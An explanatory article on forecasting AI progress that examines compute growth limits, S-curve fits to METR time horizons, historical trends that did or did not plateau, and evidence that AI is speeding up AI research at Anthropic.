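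Over a longer period, the size of the economy may limit investment growth. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. If that investment grew 70% a year and the economy 5%, it would reach 10% of GDP in early 2030. Investment growth would probably have to slow before then, unless AI made the economy grow much faster.

A developer can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its computing capacity. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, that OpenAI's spending on compute grows threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Suppose a developer has 10% of the world's AI computing capacity and grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold. Its share rises 1.6-fold a year and would reach 100% in just under five years. Its growth would have to slow towards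 the industry's rate long before then.

### How slower compute growth would delay capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by A, the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute:

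dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how much harder new improvements become to find. If E grows at a constant rate, A ends up growing λ/β times as fast. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to compute's growth rate, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too.

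A slowdown in compute growth has a much stronger effect on the forecast if algorithmic progress depends on compute than if the two are independent. Suppose compute and algorithms each contribute two doublings a year, and the time horizon doubles every seven months. If compute growth then falls to one doubling a year while algorithms keep improving at the old pace, the total falls from four doublings to three, and the horizon doubles every 9.3 months. If algorithmic progress halves too, the horizon doubles every 14 months.

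Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, a 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 as on the simple trend, and an 80% horizon of one month is delayed by seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the wait falls after the slowdown.

To test one part of the model, the researchers compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, because models within each family use nearly the same algorithms. The logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² = 0.91), although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute raised the R² to 0.95. They do not consider results from two families decisive.

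Progress in 2026 fits the model less well. OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate up to 2025. If that were still true, the recent 3.6-month doubling time would require compute to grow tenfold a year, far more than You's estimates of spending suggest, even if computing became cheaper. METR's new tasks may account for some of the difference. Reinforcement learning and AI's own help with research are other likely causes, and the model leaves out research labour by assumption.

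Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that includes it:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 · (research compute)^0.45

Doubling research compute alone speeds up progress by 37%, and doubling labour alone speeds it up by 46%. With this formula, a compute slowdown still delays capability, but AI systems that do more of the research can offset part of the delay. The delays that Whitfill and colleagues calculated are therefore better used as one scenario than as a central forecast.

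### How to check the drivers of a trend

The first step is to write the quantity as a product of factors and check whether their growth rates multiply to the observed total growth. For the largest training run, the table below lists the three main factors. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs are getting 1.4 times longer each year. The other two rates are for AI supercomputers.

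| Factor | Growth per year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold | Money, power and chip production |
| Speed of each chip | 1.6-fold | Chip design and manufacturing |
| Length of the run | 1.4-fold | Runs longer than a year are unlikely |

The three rates multiply to give 3.6-fold growth, less than the fivefold growth Epoch AI measured. Either a factor is missing, such as better use of each chip's speed, or the estimates cover different systems and periods.

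The next step is to project each factor until it reaches its limit. The length of the run will probably reach its limit first. On current trends it reaches a full year around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. If no other factor makes up for the lost growth, total growth drops from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year. Suppose spending growth also falls from 70% a year to 23%, the growth rate of the cloud companies' cash flow, and growth in the number of chips slows in proportion. Compute then still grows exponentially, but at 2.6-fold a year, so a tenfold increase takes 29 months instead of 17.

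The last step is to look for something that could replace the trend's current driver, and the best evidence for a replacement is that it already works on a small scale. IBM was selling a processor with two cores in 2001, three years before Intel gave up on its 4 GHz chip, so a forecaster could have seen how computing might keep improving without faster clocks. Developers who can't make training runs longer might spread them over several data centres or put more compute into reinforcement learning. Forecasters need to estimate a separate growth rate and limit for each substitute. Both of these depend on chips and power, and a substitute that depends on the same scarce input as the original driver may only postpone the slowdown.

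## Judging whether the curve will flatten

Every exponential trend eventually flattens or breaks, but its past values contain little information about when growth will slow. Forecasters get the timing wrong either by ignoring the eventual slowdown or by announcing a plateau too early.

### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

The most common S-curve is the logistic curve:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

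L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate at the start and t₀ is the inflection point, when growth stops accelerating and starts to slow. Long before t₀ the curve is almost the same as the exponential L · e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing the S-curve by that exponential gives

1 / (1 + e^(k(t − t₀))) = 1 − y/L

An S-curve that has reached a fraction f of its ceiling lies only a fraction f below the exponential it initially followed. The table applies this to a series that at first doubles every four months.

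| Share of the ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Current doubling time | Time left until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.0 months | 27 months |
| 5% | 5% | 4.2 months | 17 months |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| 25% | 25% | 5.3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | 8.0 months | 0 |

To tell whether the ceiling is 20 or 100 times the current value, a forecaster would have to detect whether the curve is 5% or 1% below an exponential. Measurements of AI are far less precise than that. METR (2026) estimates that the uncertainty from its choice of tasks is often a factor of two in each direction, and the curve doesn't fall that far below an exponential until its inflection point. Other reasonable ways of drawing the success curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, which is enough to make exponential growth look like a curve a third of the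 way to its ceiling.

Averaging over several models helps somewhat. If ten models each had an independent error of up to a factor of two, their average would be accurate to within about 25%, so a bend might become visible about a quarter of the way up the curve. But METR tests all the models on largely the same tasks, so they share some errors, which do not average out.

Even perfect measurements may not show whether a curve will flatten. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. Below that point, curves with different ceilings can be identical. The paper also describes a simulation of two epidemics in populations with different immunity and incubation periods. Case numbers matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply, because the early cases came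 mostly from a small group that differed from everyone else.

Curve-fitting software will often return a ceiling even when the data can't determine one. Sandberg and colleagues found that fits to early data tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current value. In their simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point moved later as the forecast date did, until the actual inflection point arrived. A forecaster who refits the curve every few months and always finds that the slowdown is just beginning has reason to suspect the fitting method.

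In a simulation in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, the fitting program found no solution when all 16 data points came from before the inflection point. With data from well past it, the estimated ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, when the true value was 1. This test was harsh because the added noise was several times larger than the earliest values. But Crozier got a similar result in *Forecasting s-curves is hard*. Even with more than 40 points from a true S-curve, the fit was wrong until the data began to level off.

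### An S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. The paper fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had also fitted a logistic curve in its original study, but found an inflection point far in the future.

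The results differed mainly because Ge and colleagues fitted the horizons rather than their logarithms. In raw minutes, the curve can miss only the largest values by much, so those values dominate a least-squares fit. The misses below are invented to show the effect.

| Model | Horizon | The curve's miss | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 10 times too high | 0.09 | 11 |
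| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 2 times too high | 29 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 10% too high | 188 | 0.02 |

Because the fit measures error in minutes, a 10% miss on GPT-5 counts about 2,000 times as much as a tenfold miss on GPT-2. The first five years of data therefore have almost no effect on the fit, which depends on about six models released from December 2024 onwards. Much of the apparent bend comes from one of these, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The horizon rose by 46 minutes in the four months between o3 and GPT-5, but by only 25 minutes in the three and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

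Fitting raw minutes makes sense when a forecaster cares about absolute errors and the measurements are equally precise at every level. But METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, so a 30-minute error is unremarkable for GPT-5 and impossible for GPT-2. Fitting the logarithm of the horizon gives equal weight to errors of the same proportion.

Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation for a plateau. They split ability into two parts, one for the base model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning:

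horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Each part follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. On this account, base models improved quickly until more scaling became too expensive, and reasoning then became the main source of improvement. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levelled off.

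The single S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential, so typical misses were about 5, 14 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison is unfair, because METR's line minimises errors in logarithms and their own curves have more adjustable numbers. They also judged every curve on the data used to fit it. They said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible.

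### The models that followed

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The single S-curve had its inflection point in June 2025, when horizons were a little over 100 minutes, so its ceiling was about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the fit, had a horizon of 289 minutes, well above that ceiling. METR published the result on 19 December, seven weeks before the paper, according to the update log on its time-horizon page.

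Adding that one result to the original horizons and refitting the same curve in raw minutes moves the best-fitting inflection point past the end of the data. Ceilings of 17 hours, 33 hours and infinity then fit almost equally well. Small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings, which METR gives as a reason for not using logistic curves.

METR published a result for Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days after the date on the paper. Cotra gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, more than three times the S-curve's ceiling, although METR had revised its tasks by then. The revision had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage takes it to about 5.4 hours. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, just below the adjusted ceiling, so the result did not strictly rule out the S-curve in February. By November the best public models had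 reached 27 hours, five times the adjusted ceiling.

The two-part model lasted longer because it allowed growth until the summer. METR's long-run exponential was at about six hours in early July 2026, and a curve that flattened from there would have been far below 27 hours by November.

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander put the paper first in a list of misidentified S-curves in his Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. That is a little harsh, because the researchers said they were not forecasting, though their conclusion does argue that the increase "is not exponential". They were also right that the existing forecast was fragile. The long-run line was wrong too, but because its estimate of 10 or 11 hours for November 2026 was too low.

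### Plateaus announced too early

Astral Codex Ten ranked forecasts of solar power second. The energy researcher Auke Hoekstra compared successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* with the solar capacity the world later installed. The agency repeatedly projected that yearly installations would level off near their latest value, but they kept growing. The world added about 17 gigawatts in 2010 and roughly 600 in 2024, an average growth rate of 29% a year. At that rate, a forecast of level installations would be 22% too low after one year, and after five years actual installations would be 3.6 times the forecast.

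The agency presents its curves as scenarios based on government policies, not forecasts, and governments did keep adding policies. But the scenarios also left out much of what was driving growth. Each doubling of total production has cut the price of solar panels by about a fifth, and cheaper panels attract more buyers. Installations would level off only if something interrupted that cycle, and nothing was due to interrupt it in the year after each edition.

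Oil forecasters made the same error with a much better argument, since the amount of oil in the ground is finite. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. US production did peak in 1970, but world production kept growing, and Sandberg and colleagues show a long series of later forecasts that the peak was imminent. Then hydraulic fracturing opened up new deposits, and by 2018 even US production had passed its 1970 record. Hubbert was right that there was a limit, but new technology increased the amount of oil that companies could profitably extract.

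Forecasters of the coronavirus pandemic found out much sooner that they were wrong. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted a peak in late October and a total of 14 million infections worldwide. When they wrote in 2021, there had already been at least ten times as many cases.

### A trend that did stop

The world airspeed record shows how ignoring limits can lead to bad forecasts. A Gloster Meteor set the record at 975 km/h in 1945, and a Lockheed YF-12A reached 3,331 km/h in 1965, so the record had doubled about every 11 years. If that trend had continued, the record would have passed 28,000 km/h, the speed at which a craft can orbit the Earth, in 1999, and would reach more than 140,000 km/h by 2026.

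The airspeed record stopped at 3,530 km/h, set by Lockheed's SR-71 in 1976. It rose by less than a tenth of a doubling after 1965, although it could have doubled three more times before reaching orbital speed. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to ramjet engines reaching their limit and to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything faster. The second reason seems more important, because engineers could build faster craft but few customers had a use for them at that price. The X-15, a rocket plane, had reached about 7,270 km/h in 1967, but it did not count towards this record because a bomber carried it into the air.

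A physical limit therefore sets the latest date by which a trend must start to flatten. Cost and demand can end the trend much earlier, so forecasters have to study them separately. The solar forecasters would have done better to study demand too, because falling prices kept increasing it.

### How successive S-curves add up

Propeller planes raised the airspeed record until they reached their limit, and then jets raised it further. A long exponential trend can be a chain of S-curves like these, if each new technology has a ceiling several times higher than the last and arrives before the last one levels off.

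Suppose a new technology reaches its inflection point every two years, and each has a ceiling ten times higher than the one before. The table shows the sum of their contributions, with each technology initially growing about 55-fold (e^4) a year. In the last column, the technology due in year 8 and all later ones never arrive.

| Year | Total if every technology arrives | Total if the chain breaks |
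|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61 | 61 |
| 5 | 127 | 127 |
| 6 | 614 | 611 |
| 7 | 1,273 | 1,093 |
| 8 | 6,144 | 1,111 |

The middle column grows tenfold every two years, but unevenly, about twofold one year and almost fivefold the next. A forecaster who looked closely at year 5 or year 7 might think the trend was ending. In year 7 the two columns differ by only 14%, so a forecaster could not tell from the data whether the next technology was coming, though a year later one total is more than five times the other.

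The inventor Ray Kurzweil generalized this pattern into what he called the law of accelerating returns. In his account, computing passed through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. As each technology neared its limits, the pressure to replace it grew, and its replacement kept computing power per dollar growing exponentially.

Critics accept much of this history but reject the law. In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves objected that such laws only describe the past and can stop holding. They also argued that understanding intelligence gets harder as researchers learn more, which would slow progress. Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies S-curves, argued that Kurzweil's long exponential must itself be the early part of a larger S-curve. Selection is another problem because people mostly draw these chains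 for technologies whose replacements arrived. Nails are a counterexample. Their real price fell by about 90% between the late 1700s and the mid-20th century, through several new manufacturing methods, and then stopped falling.

Ge and colleagues prove a related result for S-curves that multiply each other. If four components all grow from the start and level off one after another, the growth rate of their product falls in steps from four units to three, two, one and zero. On a log scale, the product bends down gradually and then flattens. A series of this kind never speeds up, but METR's has sped up since 2024. Ge and colleagues' fitted model can speed up because its reasoning component starts late, so it depends on a new component starting as well as on old ones continuing.

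They conclude that the main question in forecasting AI is whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive, and they leave it to specialists. That is reasonable, but a component that has levelled off can also start growing again, as OpenAI's pretraining did after almost three flat years.

### A default for trends nobody understands

When a forecaster has no idea what drives a trend, Astral Codex Ten recommends using Lindy's law, which assumes the trend will continue for about as long as it already has. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a similar rule in 1993.

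The rule follows from treating the present as a random moment in the trend's life. If a trend of age T will last another t years, the share of its life that has already passed is T/(T + t). At a random moment, that share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts longer than another t years only if the share is below T/(T + t), so

P(the trend lasts at least another t) = T / (T + t)

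Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes T seven years. The trend then has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting another two years and a 22% chance of ending before then. Its median remaining life is seven years. The average is infinite because the formula leaves a small chance that the trend lasts extremely long.

A forecaster can use the 22% to adjust the forecast. If growth stops completely when the trend ends, the expected growth time over the next two years is 7 · ln(9/7), or 1.76 years. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, this reduces the expected number of doublings from 6.7 to 5.9. An S-curve with its inflection point at the present would reduce the forecast much more.

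The answer depends heavily on when the trend began.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| First reasoning models, September 2024 | 20 months | 55% |

Alexander says forecasters should count time from when the trend last changed shape. Several measures of capability sped up in 2024, which favours the bottom row. But the formula gives only the chance that the trend will change, and the next change could be another speed-up.

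The rule also assumes that the forecaster knows nothing about how long such trends can last. The physicist Carlton Caves objected to Gott's version on these grounds and offered to bet that each of six elderly dogs would not live to twice its current age. Anyone who knows how long dogs live would expect him to win. For AI, the formula gives a 10% chance that the trend lasts another 63 years. At a doubling time of seven months, that would be 108 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 10^32. Limits on chips and electricity rule out that much growth in anything that depends on them.

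The present may not be a random moment either. People tend to apply the rule when a trend is attracting attention, perhaps because it has just sped up or begun to look unsustainable. The official airspeed record had been rising for about 60 years by 1965, so the rule would have given a 16% chance that it would stop rising within the next 11 years. It did stop, and someone who knew about the cost of faster aircraft could have given much higher odds. Still, 22% is a useful starting point for a two-year AI forecast, and a forecaster who moves far from it should be able to name the evidence for doing so.

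### What justifies forecasting a bend

A forecast of a slowdown is much stronger if it names a limit, a mechanism and a date. The limit must come from outside the curve being extended. For example, a test score cannot pass 100%, and an epidemic cannot infect more people than the population contains. If the ceiling is known, the logistic formula can be used to estimate the inflection point. Suppose 10% of households own a product, ownership doubles every six months and everyone will eventually buy it. The inflection point is then log₂(0.9/0.1), or 3.2, doublings away, which is 19 months. Sandberg and colleagues warn that this estimate assumes a symmetrical curve, and real curves often aren't symmetrical.

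A forecast that a trend will flatten needs a limit, a mechanism that explains why growth will slow as it approaches that limit, and a date that makes the forecast possible to check. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, has all three. It argued that the doubling time for time horizons had fallen to about 3.5 months because developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 3% of training compute and its share quadruples every year. After two years the share is 48%, and it can't quadruple again. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute. The post therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027.

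The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues measured almost the same pace as the post had. The first half of the forecast looks wrong, although the mechanism could still take effect in 2027. The table lists this forecast alongside four other forecasts or scenarios of a slowdown.

| Forecast or scenario | Limit | Mechanism | Date of the bend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
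| Moore, 1975 | Almost no wasted space left on chips | Better layouts stop adding components | About 1980 | Doubling every two years, as predicted |
| Solar power outlooks | No fixed ceiling | Policies stop expanding | Soon after each edition | Growth continued |
| Ge and colleagues' single S-curve | Estimated from the same data | None | June 2025 | Models passed the ceiling |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Total training compute | Reinforcement learning runs out of room to expand | 2026 to 2027 | No slowdown by November 2026 |
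| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI's projected spending | Less compute for training and for research | From about 2028 | Not yet known |

Moore's forecast was the most specific about what would run out. Only one of the trend's three drivers was nearly exhausted, so he predicted a new slope instead of a plateau. AI forecasters can also predict a new slope when they know the limit on one driver but not on the others. If they have a plausible mechanism for a slowdown but no date, they can keep the exponential as the main forecast and state a probability for the slowdown, starting from the duration rule and adjusting for what they know.

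## Judging whether the trend will speed up

A trend can also become faster than exponential. If growth feeds on itself, a constant doubling time is the wrong assumption. This may be true of AI progress, because better AI systems can help researchers build the next ones. Forecasters will predict too little growth if they leave out a real feedback effect, but they can arrive at almost any date if they assume one without evidence.

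### How shrinking doublings reach infinity

Under faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. Suppose the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together then take

d + 0.9d + 0.9²d + ... = d / (1 − 0.9) = 10d

so infinitely many of them fit into ten times the length of the first. If the first takes 4.5 months, the quantity becomes infinite after 45 months. Until then its value is

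y = y₀ · (1 − t/(10d))^(−6.58)

where the exponent is ln 2 / ln 0.9. The table compares this curve with an ordinary exponential for a time horizon that starts at 15 minutes.

| Months from the start | Doubling time stays at 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 42 | 161 hours | 14 million hours |
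| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The two curves differ by about 20% after one year, far less than the uncertainty in a single METR measurement, but they differ 155-fold after three years. Growth can also speed up, bending the curve upwards on a log scale, without ever reaching infinity. This happens, for example, if the yearly growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year.

Whether AI's help with research shortens doubling times depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In Whitfill and colleagues' formula, algorithms (A) improve at a percentage rate proportional to E^λ / A^β, where E is experiment compute, λ is how strongly extra research speeds progress, and β is how quickly improvements get harder to find. If E instead represents research done by AI, and rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ exceeds β by 0.15, each doubling of A takes 10% less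 time than the last. If λ is 0.15 below β, each doubling takes 11% longer and the feedback fades. A small error in either number can therefore make a forecast show growth speeding up when it will actually slow down.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. It came with a model by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic that forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast as a person and at one-thirtieth of the cost.

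The simpler version of the model extended METR's 80% time horizon from a starting point of 15 minutes, with a central estimate of 4.5 months for the first doubling. In about 40% of the simulated futures, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. In roughly another 40%, the doubling time stayed constant. The model then sped up progress in every simulated future to account for AI's help with research, so even the "exponential" futures grew faster than exponentially.

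Lifland and Jurkovic gave several reasons for shrinking doublings, none of which relied on AI's help with research:

- Horizons had grown faster in 2024 and 2025 than over the long run.
- A worker who can handle week-long tasks seems to need few extra skills for year-long ones. They guessed that going from a week to a year was about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. Each step is roughly six doublings, and 0.9^6 is about one half.
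- A superhuman AI might be able to complete tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite.
- Developers were releasing models sooner after training them.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model. titotal argued that the evidence for a recent speed-up came from few AI models, and that many other curves also fit it. No measurements supported the guess about skills, and AI models have fewer worked examples of long tasks to learn from. Lifland and Jurkovic had themselves expressed doubt about infinite horizons. Shorter release delays count against the curve because they make progress look faster than it is, and Lifland agreed to stop using them as evidence for it.

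The curve also made the forecast insensitive to its other inputs. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of 1.5 months, and Lifland thought ten years, which is 80 times as long. That difference changes the arrival date by 28 months if the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, but by less than eight if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely arrival date, although the median moved to 2035. On the shrinking curve alone, starting 60 billion times lower delays Jurkovic's threshold by only 15 months. Yet all of this depended on the 10% reduction, which was a fixed number with no uncertainty range.

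Past data could not show whether the trend would speed up. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's time horizons. They matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The model's central curves fitted worse than either. When run backwards, its formula for how much AI speeds up research implied that progress was already more than 50% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic estimated the speedup from AI at 3% to 30%. A chart the team had circulated looked closer to the data, but Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced it.

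Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility, defended including a best guess for every relevant factor, and challenged others to produce a better forecast. Lifland was already revising the model. The new version treated the 10% as uncertain and moved the median of Lifland's preferred method about two years later, to 2030. It also gave growth a roughly 90% chance of becoming faster than exponential at some point, often after a delay, which titotal considered just as poorly justified.

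The same assumption remained a problem after the team, now the AI Futures Project, built a new model. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) listed disagreement over faster-than-exponential horizons among the method's "huge weaknesses", because it could lead to vastly different predictions. The team added a method based on uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that uplift for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic rose from 1.4 to 1.6 in the first part of 2026. That is a 14% rise in uplift, but a 50% rise in uplift minus 1.

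### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

The best public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's study of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

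The main published measurement of a speed-up comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. That last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

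METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders cannot check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so seeing it might not settle the question. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

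To double overall AI progress, researchers' work has to much more than double in speed, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Suppose compute and algorithms each contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute grows no faster, algorithms have to contribute three units to double the total to four. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold increase in algorithmic progress. If experiments depend equally on researchers' work and on compute, the work has to speed up by the square of that increase, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the work now has to speed up about tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold speed-up.

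Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds even a sevenfold speed-up hard to believe. In the formula with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, a sevenfold speed-up has the same effect as multiplying compute by 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 11. Anthropic should then prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, their median answer was 30% of compute, which implies a speed-up of only 1.3-fold. That probably understates AI's total contribution, because OpenAI asked them to compare with using an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with having no AI.

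Compute for experiments may explain part of the gap. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute. Doubling experiment compute from its usual amount would multiply overall progress by 1.24, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. In a later post, Tadepalli calculated that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This matters for forecasts because chips and money limit how long experiment compute can grow faster than usual.

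### A jump, a change of slope or a late arrival

Anthropic's scores also fit a less dramatic account. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart with a one-off jump at Mythos, a family of models larger than Anthropic's Opus models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from the first Mythos model raised the figure to 1.69. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently became twice as fast.

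A single jump does not fit the data on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models could be read as a single jump at Mythos, but the unreleased models on METR's chart continue to rise steeply afterwards. The choice between the remaining accounts makes little difference to a one-year forecast. The earlier slope was about 15 points a year, so a 1.9-times speed-up gives 29 points and a 1.63-times speed-up gives 25. The four-point difference is less than one doubling of the time horizon. The choice matters more for explaining the speed-up, because if a larger model accounts for part of the gain, feedback accounts for less of it.

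Anthropic's speedup might also have the same cause as an earlier one at OpenAI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argued in November 2026 that the faster growth of the ECI since 2024 began as an acceleration at OpenAI, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster then, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. If each company sped up once, Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later. This fits METR's view that factors other than AI contributed to the speedup in late 2025. It doesn't explain why the effect took so long, given that Anthropic released a model with a reasoning mode in February 2025.

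An industry's total growth rate can rise even when no company's growth rate does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds this pattern in revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, while combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026. If one company starts with revenue of 90 and triples it every year, and another starts with 10 and grows tenfold every year, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. The total can never grow more than tenfold in a year, because neither company does, so a forecaster who extended the rise in those three rates would eventually predict growth that is too fast.

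### How the AI Futures Project responded

The AI Futures Project had been moving its forecast dates earlier since the spring. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. One reason for the change was a shorter estimate of the horizon's current doubling time, 4 to 4.5 months instead of 5.5.

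The November revision was larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. (Taking 80% of a doubling on the log scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive they had, had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4%. They now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would prefer to the best human research team working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given that a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their methods gave these dates:

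| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend how much the speed-up grows with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

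The agreement between these dates is weaker support than it looks, because several of the methods use data from the same company. The February date has a further problem. If a model gave less than a 4% chance to an event that then happened, the model may be wrong in ways that affect the rest of the forecast. Keeping only the simulations that match the event corrects the model's inputs but not its structure, and the ones that remain are likely to be extreme in other ways too. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. They looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusions.

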